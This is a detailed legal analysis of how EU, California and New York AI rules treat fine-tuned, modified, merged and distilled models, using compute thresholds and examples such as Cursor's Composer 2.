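Under the draft, a modifier became a systemic-risk provider if the original model was below 10^25, the combined total was above it, and the modifier knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original model's figure. The AI Office reasoned that there would be no earlier systemic-risk assessment of the original to rely on.

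*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for the rule's removal. It pointed out that if a model was just below 10^25, a small company could become a systemic-risk provider by making a minor change. Companies might also avoid small safety improvements to stay under the threshold. This criticism is fair, because adding about 1% to an original of 9.9 × 10^24 would have been enough to reach the threshold. But the Commission could have kept the rule for modifications above some minimum size instead of removing it altogether.

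The Commission could still argue that moving a model into the top tier is a significant change in systemic risk, which would make the second company a provider under the general test. It could also designate the model as having systemic risk, though it would still need to identify a provider to carry out the duties. If the second company had added 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37.5% of the original compute, it would have been a provider anyway, and the systemic-risk duties would presumably have applied because the total would have been 1.1 × 10^25.

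### Cursor's Composer 2

When the Commission published the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach a third of the original compute. The draft had used fixed amounts instead. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an explanatory post published on artificialintelligenceact.eu in April 2025, stated that no publicly available model met the draft's modification threshold.

An apparently clear case arose within a year, in March 2026, when Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that Cursor confirmed it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). According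 to Dataconomy, a Cursor co-founder conceded that the company should have named the base model in its announcement.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor continued pre-training the base model on a large collection of data, mostly code, then trained it to handle longer inputs, fine-tuned it on selected programming tasks, and finally applied reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

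On those figures, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor's share of the total was three quarters, and a quarter would have been enough to reach the threshold. Robinson may not have counted compute exactly as the Commission does, but the margin is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter.

If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it therefore looks like the provider of a general-purpose model. Cursor might reply that a coding model isn't general-purpose. The AI Office's draft guidelines gave that argument some support, with an example of a model trained only on code that might fall outside the rules because it could do nothing else. The final guidelines omit the example and specify that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also began as a general model, so the argument seems weak unless Cursor can show that the model has lost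 most of its other abilities.

Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and provides computers for training them. This is unlikely to shift responsibility to Moonshot, which had already released the weights. It also does little to reduce Cursor's responsibility, because the Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has someone else develop a model and markets it under its own name.

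Whether Composer 2 has systemic risk depends on the absolute amount of compute, which Robinson didn't give. The newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5, also based on Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time. Using that number in the usual formula, and taking Moonshot's share of the compute as a quarter, the total for Composer 2 passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 if Moonshot trained the base on more than about 13 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 52 trillion to pass it alone. So the original model could quite possibly fall below the threshold and the modified one above it.

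Cursor followed in May 2026 with Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the model's total compute, more than five times the base model's share. The guidelines don't settle whether Composer 2.5 is a new model or a version of Composer 2. The lifecycle rule counts from a large pre-training run, and the only obvious candidate is Moonshot's.

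### Objections to the one-third test

Most of the industry's criticism during the consultation was about using compute at all. The software trade group BSA (2025) asked for a more flexible approach based on risk. *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules*, from the financial industry group AFME, reported its members' concern about compute as the only test for general-purpose models. The Commission replied that companies can at least estimate compute fairly easily. The AI Office considered benchmarks too immature to provide reliable criteria, but the Commission has left open using them later.

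In a separate statement on the guidelines, BSA argued that modifiers should count as providers only if they significantly *increase* a model's core capabilities and risks. The Commission looks for a significant "change", so a company that uses a lot of compute to make a model safer or more specialized can become a provider even if the risks go down. BSA gave the example of a company that adapts a model to filter emails, but hardly anyone would use a third of the original training compute on that, so the one-third test would rarely make such a company a provider.

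*Key concerns* also proposed letting companies use capability tests instead of compute. A modified model would pass if it scored no higher than the original in most of the relevant benchmark categories. The Commission didn't adopt this test for deciding who is a provider. It would help when a modification uses a lot of compute but has little effect, but it could miss a modification that removes the safeguards without changing the scores.

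The main reason to worry that the one-third test covers too little is that a modifier can make a model more dangerous by training it to stop refusing harmful requests, which may take very little compute. The original developer of an open-weight model can't supervise everyone who downloads it. If the developer has the open-source exemption, it would lose it by forbidding modification in the licence, although the Commission does allow proportionate licence terms against seriously harmful uses. For models with systemic risk, the Commission's approach leaves the original developer to anticipate such changes in its systemic-risk assessment before release. Other models don't require that assessment.

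## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its rule for derivatives

Under California's SB 1047, a company that trained a very large AI model would have been responsible for most altered copies of it, including copies that other people made. Responsibility would have passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

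### Covered models and their derivatives

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power used cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the number of operations every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

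The cost condition mattered because compute was getting cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* a rough estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, a model was covered only if its training took more than about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that threshold would have risen as prices fell.

A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

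- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had changed without fine-tuning it, for example by connecting it to tools or removing its safeguards;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

The bill counted a change to the weights as fine-tuning only if it involved additional data, so a quantised copy would presumably have come under the second item. The fourth item extended to whole products, so a chatbot app built on a covered model would have been a derivative of that model, however much software the app's maker had added. Every item on the list is a copy, and a distilled student that starts from random weights isn't a copy of its teacher, so it seems to have fallen outside the definition.

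### What the original developer owed

The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol for a covered model and its derivatives before training the model. The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to add safeguards against such harm, and could not release the model if the model or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of causing it.

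Some duties covered only the copies that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut down those copies and had to report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours, but neither duty applied to copies that other people had downloaded. The developer was also not responsible for harm that its model had not caused or "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether a malicious person could have done the same damage without the developer's model.

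The bill would have voided licence terms that passed the developer's liability on to users. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations.

### When fine-tuning made a new covered model

Suppose company A trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At $70 million per 10^26, the compute cost $140 million, so the model was covered. Company B then downloaded the weights and spent $14 million fine-tuning them with 2 × 10^25 operations. That number of operations was below the compute threshold for fine-tuning, so the result was a derivative. Company A's duties extended to the derivative, and company B had none.

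If company B had instead used 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $28 million, it would have passed both thresholds. The result would have been a new covered model, and company B, as its developer, would have needed its own safety protocol, tests and annual audits. The fine-tuning would have used 20% of the original compute, below the one-third threshold that the EU later adopted.

Company A would still have had some responsibility in the second case. Its protocol would have had to address the risk that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. It might also have had to argue in court about whether releasing its weights had materially enabled any harm company B's model caused.

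The thresholds were the same no matter who did the fine-tuning. If company A had fine-tuned its own model with 4 × 10^25 operations, the result would also have been a new covered model, whereas the European Commission would treat it as the same model as before. Below the threshold, company A's update would have been a derivative, and the company would not have had to file a separate statement of compliance for it.

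A series of small modifications was harder to classify. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that nobody would have duties unless their own fine-tuning reached the threshold. If three unconnected companies each added 2 × 10^25 operations in turn, none of them would become a developer. But the final copy would have received 6 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, and the bill didn't make clear whether it would still be a derivative for which company A had to answer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to deal with companies that deliberately split their training.

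### How the threshold changed between drafts

| Version (2024) | When an altered copy stopped being a derivative | Limit for a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April | Never | None |
| 5 June | Fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute | 5 × 10^25 |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 |
| Final text, August | Fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million | 3 × 10^25 and $10 million |

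The California Legislature's April draft treated any modified copy of a model as a derivative and excluded only models trained entirely independently. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explained at the time that all the duties fell on the original developer, not on the maker of a derivative. Read literally, the draft would have let a company use ten times the original compute on further training and leave the first developer responsible for the result.

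The 25% rule in the June draft fixed this. Like the EU's later one-third test, it depended on the original model's compute, but the California bill would also have required developers to supply enough information to calculate the fraction.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed the fixed figure. A modifier no longer needed to know how much compute had been used to train the original model, and the final bill dropped the duty to disclose it. But the new figure had the same drawback as the fixed thresholds in the EU's 2025 draft, because it was a smaller share of the original compute for larger models. It was 30% for a model trained with just above 10^26 operations, and would have been 3% for one trained with 10^27. The state agency could have raised the figure from 2027.

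The committee also closed a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that someone else own them, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy.

The committee doubted that the threshold was in the right place. It compared a leaked, possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4 with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. Yet the original developer would have been responsible for any fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". The comparison suggests that a developer would have had to anticipate a huge range of modifications, although a change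 in behaviour can be harmless, such as a new writing style. The committee therefore wanted the agency to be able to adjust the threshold as evidence came in.

Wiener's August amendments added the $10 million floor to protect people who fine-tune open-weight models. The floor made no immediate difference because, at $70 million per 10^26 operations, reaching the compute threshold already cost $21 million. It would have started to matter if prices fell by about half or the agency lowered the compute threshold.

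The amendment seems to have introduced a drafting mistake. The $10 million condition also appears in the final definition of a *derivative*, which covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This can't have been the intention, since most fine-tuning is cheap and the committee's version had no such condition. The section-by-section summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The wording confused at least one set of lawyers. The legal blog Inside Global Tech told readers that a fine-tuned derivative needed *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations. A court could probably have repaired the clause, because the bill provided for a liberal interpretation to serve its purposes.

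### The dispute over open-weight models

Companies that release open-weight models objected that they would be held responsible for the actions of people they could not control. Meta complained to Wiener of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce, which the Assembly committee quoted, argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. According to an August 2024 letter to Wiener on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, developers would respond to the bill by no longer releasing open models, which smaller companies depend on.

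Mozilla (2024), writing with the research group EleutherAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, did not object to developers having some responsibility, but wanted each party's share to match its ability to cause or reduce harm. It also warned that developers would have to certify outcomes that might be impossible to certify. A week later, Wiener's amendments replaced the requirement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.

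Supporters thought that the original developer was best able to prevent harm because it knew how it had trained the model, could test it before anyone else had the weights, and decided whether to publish them. The Assembly committee rewrote the definition of "developer" to focus on people in a position to comply with the bill. Mowshowitz, defending the 25% rule, argued that a company that had done most of the work on a model should bear the consequences. He also argued that if any fine-tuning ended the developer's responsibility, open-weight developers would never be responsible for anything, since anyone can easily undo a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Wiener* reported that Wiener had promised developers wouldn't be liable once someone else had significantly fine-tuned their model, though the bill ended up defining "significantly" as a very large amount of training.

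As the critics said, a company can't control weights after publishing them, and the bill's rules on shutdowns and incident reports allowed for this. But its central duty applied before release, when the company could still test what would happen if someone removed the safeguards. If the tests showed an unreasonable risk, the company could not have published the weights, though it might still have been able to sell access to the model through an API. The bill could therefore have prevented some open releases, and whether that was a flaw depends mainly on how dangerous those models were. In June 2024, the committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute needed to fall under the bill, which would therefore have affected few open releases at first, if any.

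The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made nearly the opposite complaint in *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (April 2024). It argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and anything built on them, and so would discourage new competitors from training their own. This reasonably described the April draft, under which a company could build on someone else's covered model without taking on any duties but had to meet all of them if it trained a comparable model itself. The later thresholds reduced this advantage without removing it.

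### The governor's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered both too little and too much. It regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous or more so. It also applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He wanted the rules to account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In a response published by his office, Senator Wiener complained that the governor had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

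The first objection has some force. The bill would have missed models that were small from the start, and probably also small models distilled from covered ones. The second is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't know where people will use them, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't need a model that a hospital or a bank has deployed.

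Newsom agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention derivatives or open-weight models. SB 53, the frontier model law that California passed in 2025, refers to "substantially modified" versions rather than derivatives.

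## California's SB 53 and the substantially modified frontier model

SB 53, the California law in force since 1 January 2026, mostly makes it unnecessary to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A developer has to publish a report when it releases either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so it only needs to know whether a change is substantial. The largest developers must write their own criteria for that. A company that modifies someone else's model usually has no duties under the law, which covers only companies that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model.

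Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law doesn't forbid dangerous releases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, called it a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but not to meet any particular standard.

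### Whose compute counts

The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the operations used for the original training run and for any further training, or other significant change, that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

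The preceding model doesn't have to be a frontier model itself. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then upgrades it twice, using 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning each time. The first upgrade brings the total to 9 × 10^25 and the second to 1.1 × 10^26, so only the model produced by the second upgrade is a frontier model.

The duties fall on "frontier developers". A company is one if it has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, this is what happens when a second company continues training a first company's model:

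| First company's compute | Second company's compute | Is the result a frontier model? | Who is a frontier developer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Yes | First company |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | First company |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Both |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Second company |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Probably | Neither |

A small company that fine-tunes a frontier model therefore produces another frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. This is true even if the company uses 4 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, enough to pass SB 1047's compute threshold.

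Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the bill passed, also concluded that downstream fine-tuners would have no duties. It predicted that large companies would commonly license someone else's base model and customize it. One reader disputed the conclusion in the comments, arguing that if a model's total compute includes the original training run, a fine-tuner's total should include it too. The bill's text gives this some support, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the same method of counting. But a court would probably reject that reading, because it would make anyone who briefly fine-tuned a frontier model a frontier developer, and the condition about a company's own compute would have almost no effect.

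### Two companies with 6 × 10^25 operations each

Suppose company A pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no connection with A, downloads them and trains the model further with another 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself, so the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report on it or tell the state about a serious incident.

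Reading "the developer" as a single company that carried out both the original run and the later training would avoid this odd result. Company B's model would then have a total of only 6 × 10^25 operations and wouldn't be a frontier model. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) supports the opposite reading, because its summary omits the words "the developer applies" and counts any subsequent modification. The choice hardly matters in practice, since nobody has duties under either reading. In the EU, by contrast, company B would easily pass the one-third threshold, because it used as much compute as company A.

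Two separate companies could plausibly do training on this scale. Cursor did about three quarters of the training for Composer 2 on top of Moonshot's base model, though the total may well have been below California's threshold. At the rough 2024 price of $70 million per 10^26 operations, each half of the training in the example would cost about $42 million.

Companies could also split a training run on purpose. SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies under common control but has no similar rule for their compute. A court might decide that a parent company had itself used the compute of a subsidiary it directed. It would be harder to apply the law to two independent partners who split a run.

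### What the report contains

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A developer can include this information in its system card or model card.

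"Large frontier developers" must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million.

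All revenue counts, not only revenue from AI, so a bank or a supermarket chain that trained its own frontier model would be a large frontier developer. Out of Control objected that the risk from a model has nothing to do with its developer's revenue. That seems right about the risk, although a small company may be less able to afford the extra work. When a smaller developer substantially modifies its model, it can describe the model's languages and intended uses in the new report without mentioning whether the model has become more dangerous.

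### How developers define a substantial modification

The statute's definitions don't include "substantially modified". Each large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require" a new report (quoted in Inside Global Tech, 2025). The developer must comply with its framework. It can rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they must apply "substantially modified" without any published criteria.

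Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an explicit two-part test for later versions of a model. The later version must have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google must believe that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To check for new capabilities, Google compares versions at the end of a post-training run with the last fully assessed version. It looks at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

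Whether a change appears material can depend on which earlier version is used for comparison. If each of five updates raised a benchmark score by three points, comparing each with the one before might never show a material change, even though the fifth would be 15 points ahead of the last version that Google fully assessed.

Google's test has a gap because both conditions depend on an increase in capability. An update that makes a model more willing to answer dangerous questions, but no better at answering them, may raise the risk a lot, yet it isn't a substantial modification under the test's wording. Frontier Risk's commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the clearer process for reassessing new versions but criticized the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

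*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from the research organisation METR, uses broader wording and draws on both the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53. Under the template, a developer repeats its full risk assessment after a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do, how the developer has configured it, or what tools and access it has. The update that made a model more willing to help would count as a change in what it tends to do. The developer also runs lighter tests, for instance after each post-training phase and whenever "effective compute" doubles.

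OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers both the California law and the EU's Code of Practice, and treats the report that each requires as the same document (OpenAI, 2026). But it does not expressly define "substantially modified". The closest passage commits OpenAI to updating a report when something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risks, such as further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. This commitment closely follows the EU's Code and is limited to models "subject to the EU AI Act".

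That is an odd limit in a document also meant to satisfy California. OpenAI could point to another passage, not limited to the EU, which describes lighter tests it runs when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These tests help it decide whether a report needs updating. But SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it decides that a modification is substantial, and describing when it runs tests only partly explains that.

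Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a framework for the law, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic also proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards after substantially modifying a model, but it did not say there what counts as substantial. xAI followed with a framework dated 30 December, which it described as complying with SB 53 (xAI, 2025), and then issued another that took effect on 30 June 2026.

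The same update could therefore have different results under each wording. If a developer connected an existing model to new tools without retraining it, METR's wording would call for a new assessment whenever the change was material. OpenAI's would call for an updated report, at least for models under the EU Act, if the integration materially increased the risk. Under Google's, the result would depend on whether the tools counted as giving the model new capabilities.

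### Modified by whom?

Out of Control also objected that the bill didn't specify who must do the modifying for a model to count as a "substantially modified version". This left unclear whether the original developer would owe a new report if a stranger altered its open-weight model. The developer may not know about the change, and the person who made it may be anonymous. The newsletter proposed adding a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer.

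For most third-party modifications, probably nobody owes a report. The duty, as Goodwin (2025) quotes it, applies to a frontier developer "deploying" the modified version, and the statute defines deploying as making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer that publishes its weights doesn't deploy a copy that someone else later alters. Whoever alters the copy and offers it to others is deploying it, but they aren't a frontier developer unless they used more than 10^26 operations of their own.

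The statute is less clear about a customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers. The developer then makes the modified version available to the customer, which is arguably deployment. The statute's definition of deployment excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model. That exclusion might cover the fine-tuning itself, but probably not a year of ordinary use afterwards.

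The original developer also keeps some responsibility for what others do with its model. The law defines deploying a model to include making it available for "modification", and defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable risks to which a developer's deployment materially contributes. A large developer planning to publish weights should therefore consider in its risk assessment that someone may remove the safeguards. If a modified copy later contributes to a disaster of the kind the law describes, the original developer may have to report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

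### Enforcement and the annual review

California's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million.

In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When a company writes the criteria and also judges whether its model meets them, the state would have trouble proving a violation unless the criteria are fairly precise. The same difficulty could arise in a case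 about whether a modification was substantial, although this dispute didn't concern that question.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. When the law passed, only a few models were thought to exceed the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

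The department could recommend a rule for two companies that each contribute part of the compute, but only the legislature can adopt it. The department's mandate doesn't cover the meaning of "substantially modified", which developers would still decide for themselves.

A federal bill from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would take that decision away from them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set criteria for substantial modifications. The summary also defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained a frontier model, whatever the entity's own share of the compute. Company B in the example above would probably be a frontier developer under this definition, but so might someone who made only a small change. The bill would override state laws such as SB 53 on transparency, audits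 and incident reporting for frontier models.

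## New York's RAISE Act and the treatment of distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally treated some distilled models as frontier models, but an amendment removed that rule. Under the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if the compute for its training cost more than $5 million. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's definition instead, which depends only on how much compute went into training. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

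Distillation complicates any rule based on training compute, because a student model that learns from a teacher's outputs benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. Lawmakers can ignore the teacher or take it into account in some way. New York has now tried both approaches.

### The two definitions

The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. It also included a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to" such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. An earlier print of the bill set no minimum cost for distilled models, so even one made by a hobbyist could have counted as a frontier model.

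The Act based a model's cost on its final training run, priced at average cloud rates. At the rough 2024 price of $70 million per 10^26 operations, the $5 million threshold for distilled models bought about 7 × 10^24 operations. An ordinary model had to cost 20 times as much, or $100 million, before the Act covered it.

The Act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique (training on examples that include the desired answer) that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Nearly every part of this definition left a loophole. It excluded students that were as large as their teacher or clearly weaker. It arguably also excluded reinforcement learning in which the teacher only graded the student's attempts, since that may not be supervised learning. A model distilled from a student fell outside the definition too,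 because the teacher itself had to pass the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million.

The duties also applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million student would have had no duties. So the clause would mainly have affected companies that sold a big frontier model alongside smaller ones distilled from it. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, record their tests and put appropriate safeguards in place for each small model that qualified, and they could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have had to examine whether someone could use their model to create another frontier model in a more dangerous form. Since a $5 million student could be a frontier model, this seems to have included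 distillation by outsiders.

The New York State Senate's amending bill for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The definition has no minimum cost and doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the definition was copied nearly verbatim from SB 53. A company that distills its frontier model into a small one will usually have to publish a transparency report for the original but not for the small one.

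### Why New York changed the definition

In a memorandum quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected in general terms that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly exact copy of SB 53. Legislators then won back a few stricter provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The technology industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules.

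These are all reasons for copying California's law, and none of them is specific to distillation. The clause seems to have disappeared because SB 53 had no similar clause.

The legislature also replaced the test based on compute spending with one based on revenue. Route Fifty pointed out that the old test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where AI companies generally have lower revenues. The amended Act applies the fuller set of duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the threshold California uses.

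Hochul's memorandum on her agreement with the legislature, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, says that when a developer reports an incident involving a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party", the report may describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. She evidently expected original developers to report some incidents involving altered copies. The amended Act's reporting section doesn't repeat this provision. It requires a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", which leaves unclear whether a copy fine-tuned by an unaffiliated party still counts as the developer's own. The new office that will run the scheme, in the state's Department of Financial Services, could settle the question by making a rule.

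### What the EU counts

The EU has no separate category for distilled models. When a developer checks a student model against the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the European Commission lets the developer leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. The Commission gives no reason, but one may be that a developer using another company's model over the internet usually can't find out how much compute was used to train it.

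The compute used to *run* the teacher does count, even for text that the developer discarded, unless the text is public. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other data on the internet. Developers can also leave out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

The rule is stricter when a developer merges models or starts from an existing one, because the compute used to train the reused weights counts. Merging two unrelated models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even though averaging the weights takes almost no compute.

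People often merge two fine-tuned versions of the same original model, and the guidelines don't specify whether the original's compute then counts once or twice. Suppose the original took 8 × 10^24 operations and each fine-tuning took 10^23. The total is 8.2 × 10^24 if the original counts once, which is below the threshold, but 1.62 × 10^25 if it counts twice, which is above it. Counting it once makes more sense, because the developer carried out those operations only once.

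Under the Commission's approach, whether a large model's training compute counts toward a smaller model therefore depends on how the smaller model inherits its abilities. If a developer makes the small model by deleting parts of the large one and training what remains to imitate the original, the large model's compute should count, because the small model starts from existing weights. If the developer starts from random weights and uses the large model only as a teacher, that compute doesn't count, even though the two small models could end up equally capable. The Commission exempts "parent" models used in distillation, and the more natural reading is that this exemption covers the large model's role as a teacher and not the weights it supplied. But one could argue that the exemption also applies when weights are reused, because the large model is a parent used in distillation in that case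 too.

### One student under each rule

Suppose a frontier model has a trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost about $210 million at the 2024 price. Another company uses this model to generate 20 trillion tokens of text, keeps the best 10 trillion and trains a student model with 150 billion parameters on them. The student starts from random weights and ends up with similar abilities.

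Training the student takes

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations.

The Commission provides no formula for generating text, but running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Writing the text therefore takes about

2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Total | Status of the student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
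| New York, original Act | The student's final training run | 9 × 10^24 (about $6.3 million) | Frontier model |
| New York as amended, and California | The student's own training | 9 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model |
| EU | The student's training and all the generated text | 4.9 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| A hypothetical rule that also added the teacher's training | All of the above, plus the teacher's training | 3.5 × 10^26 | Above every threshold |

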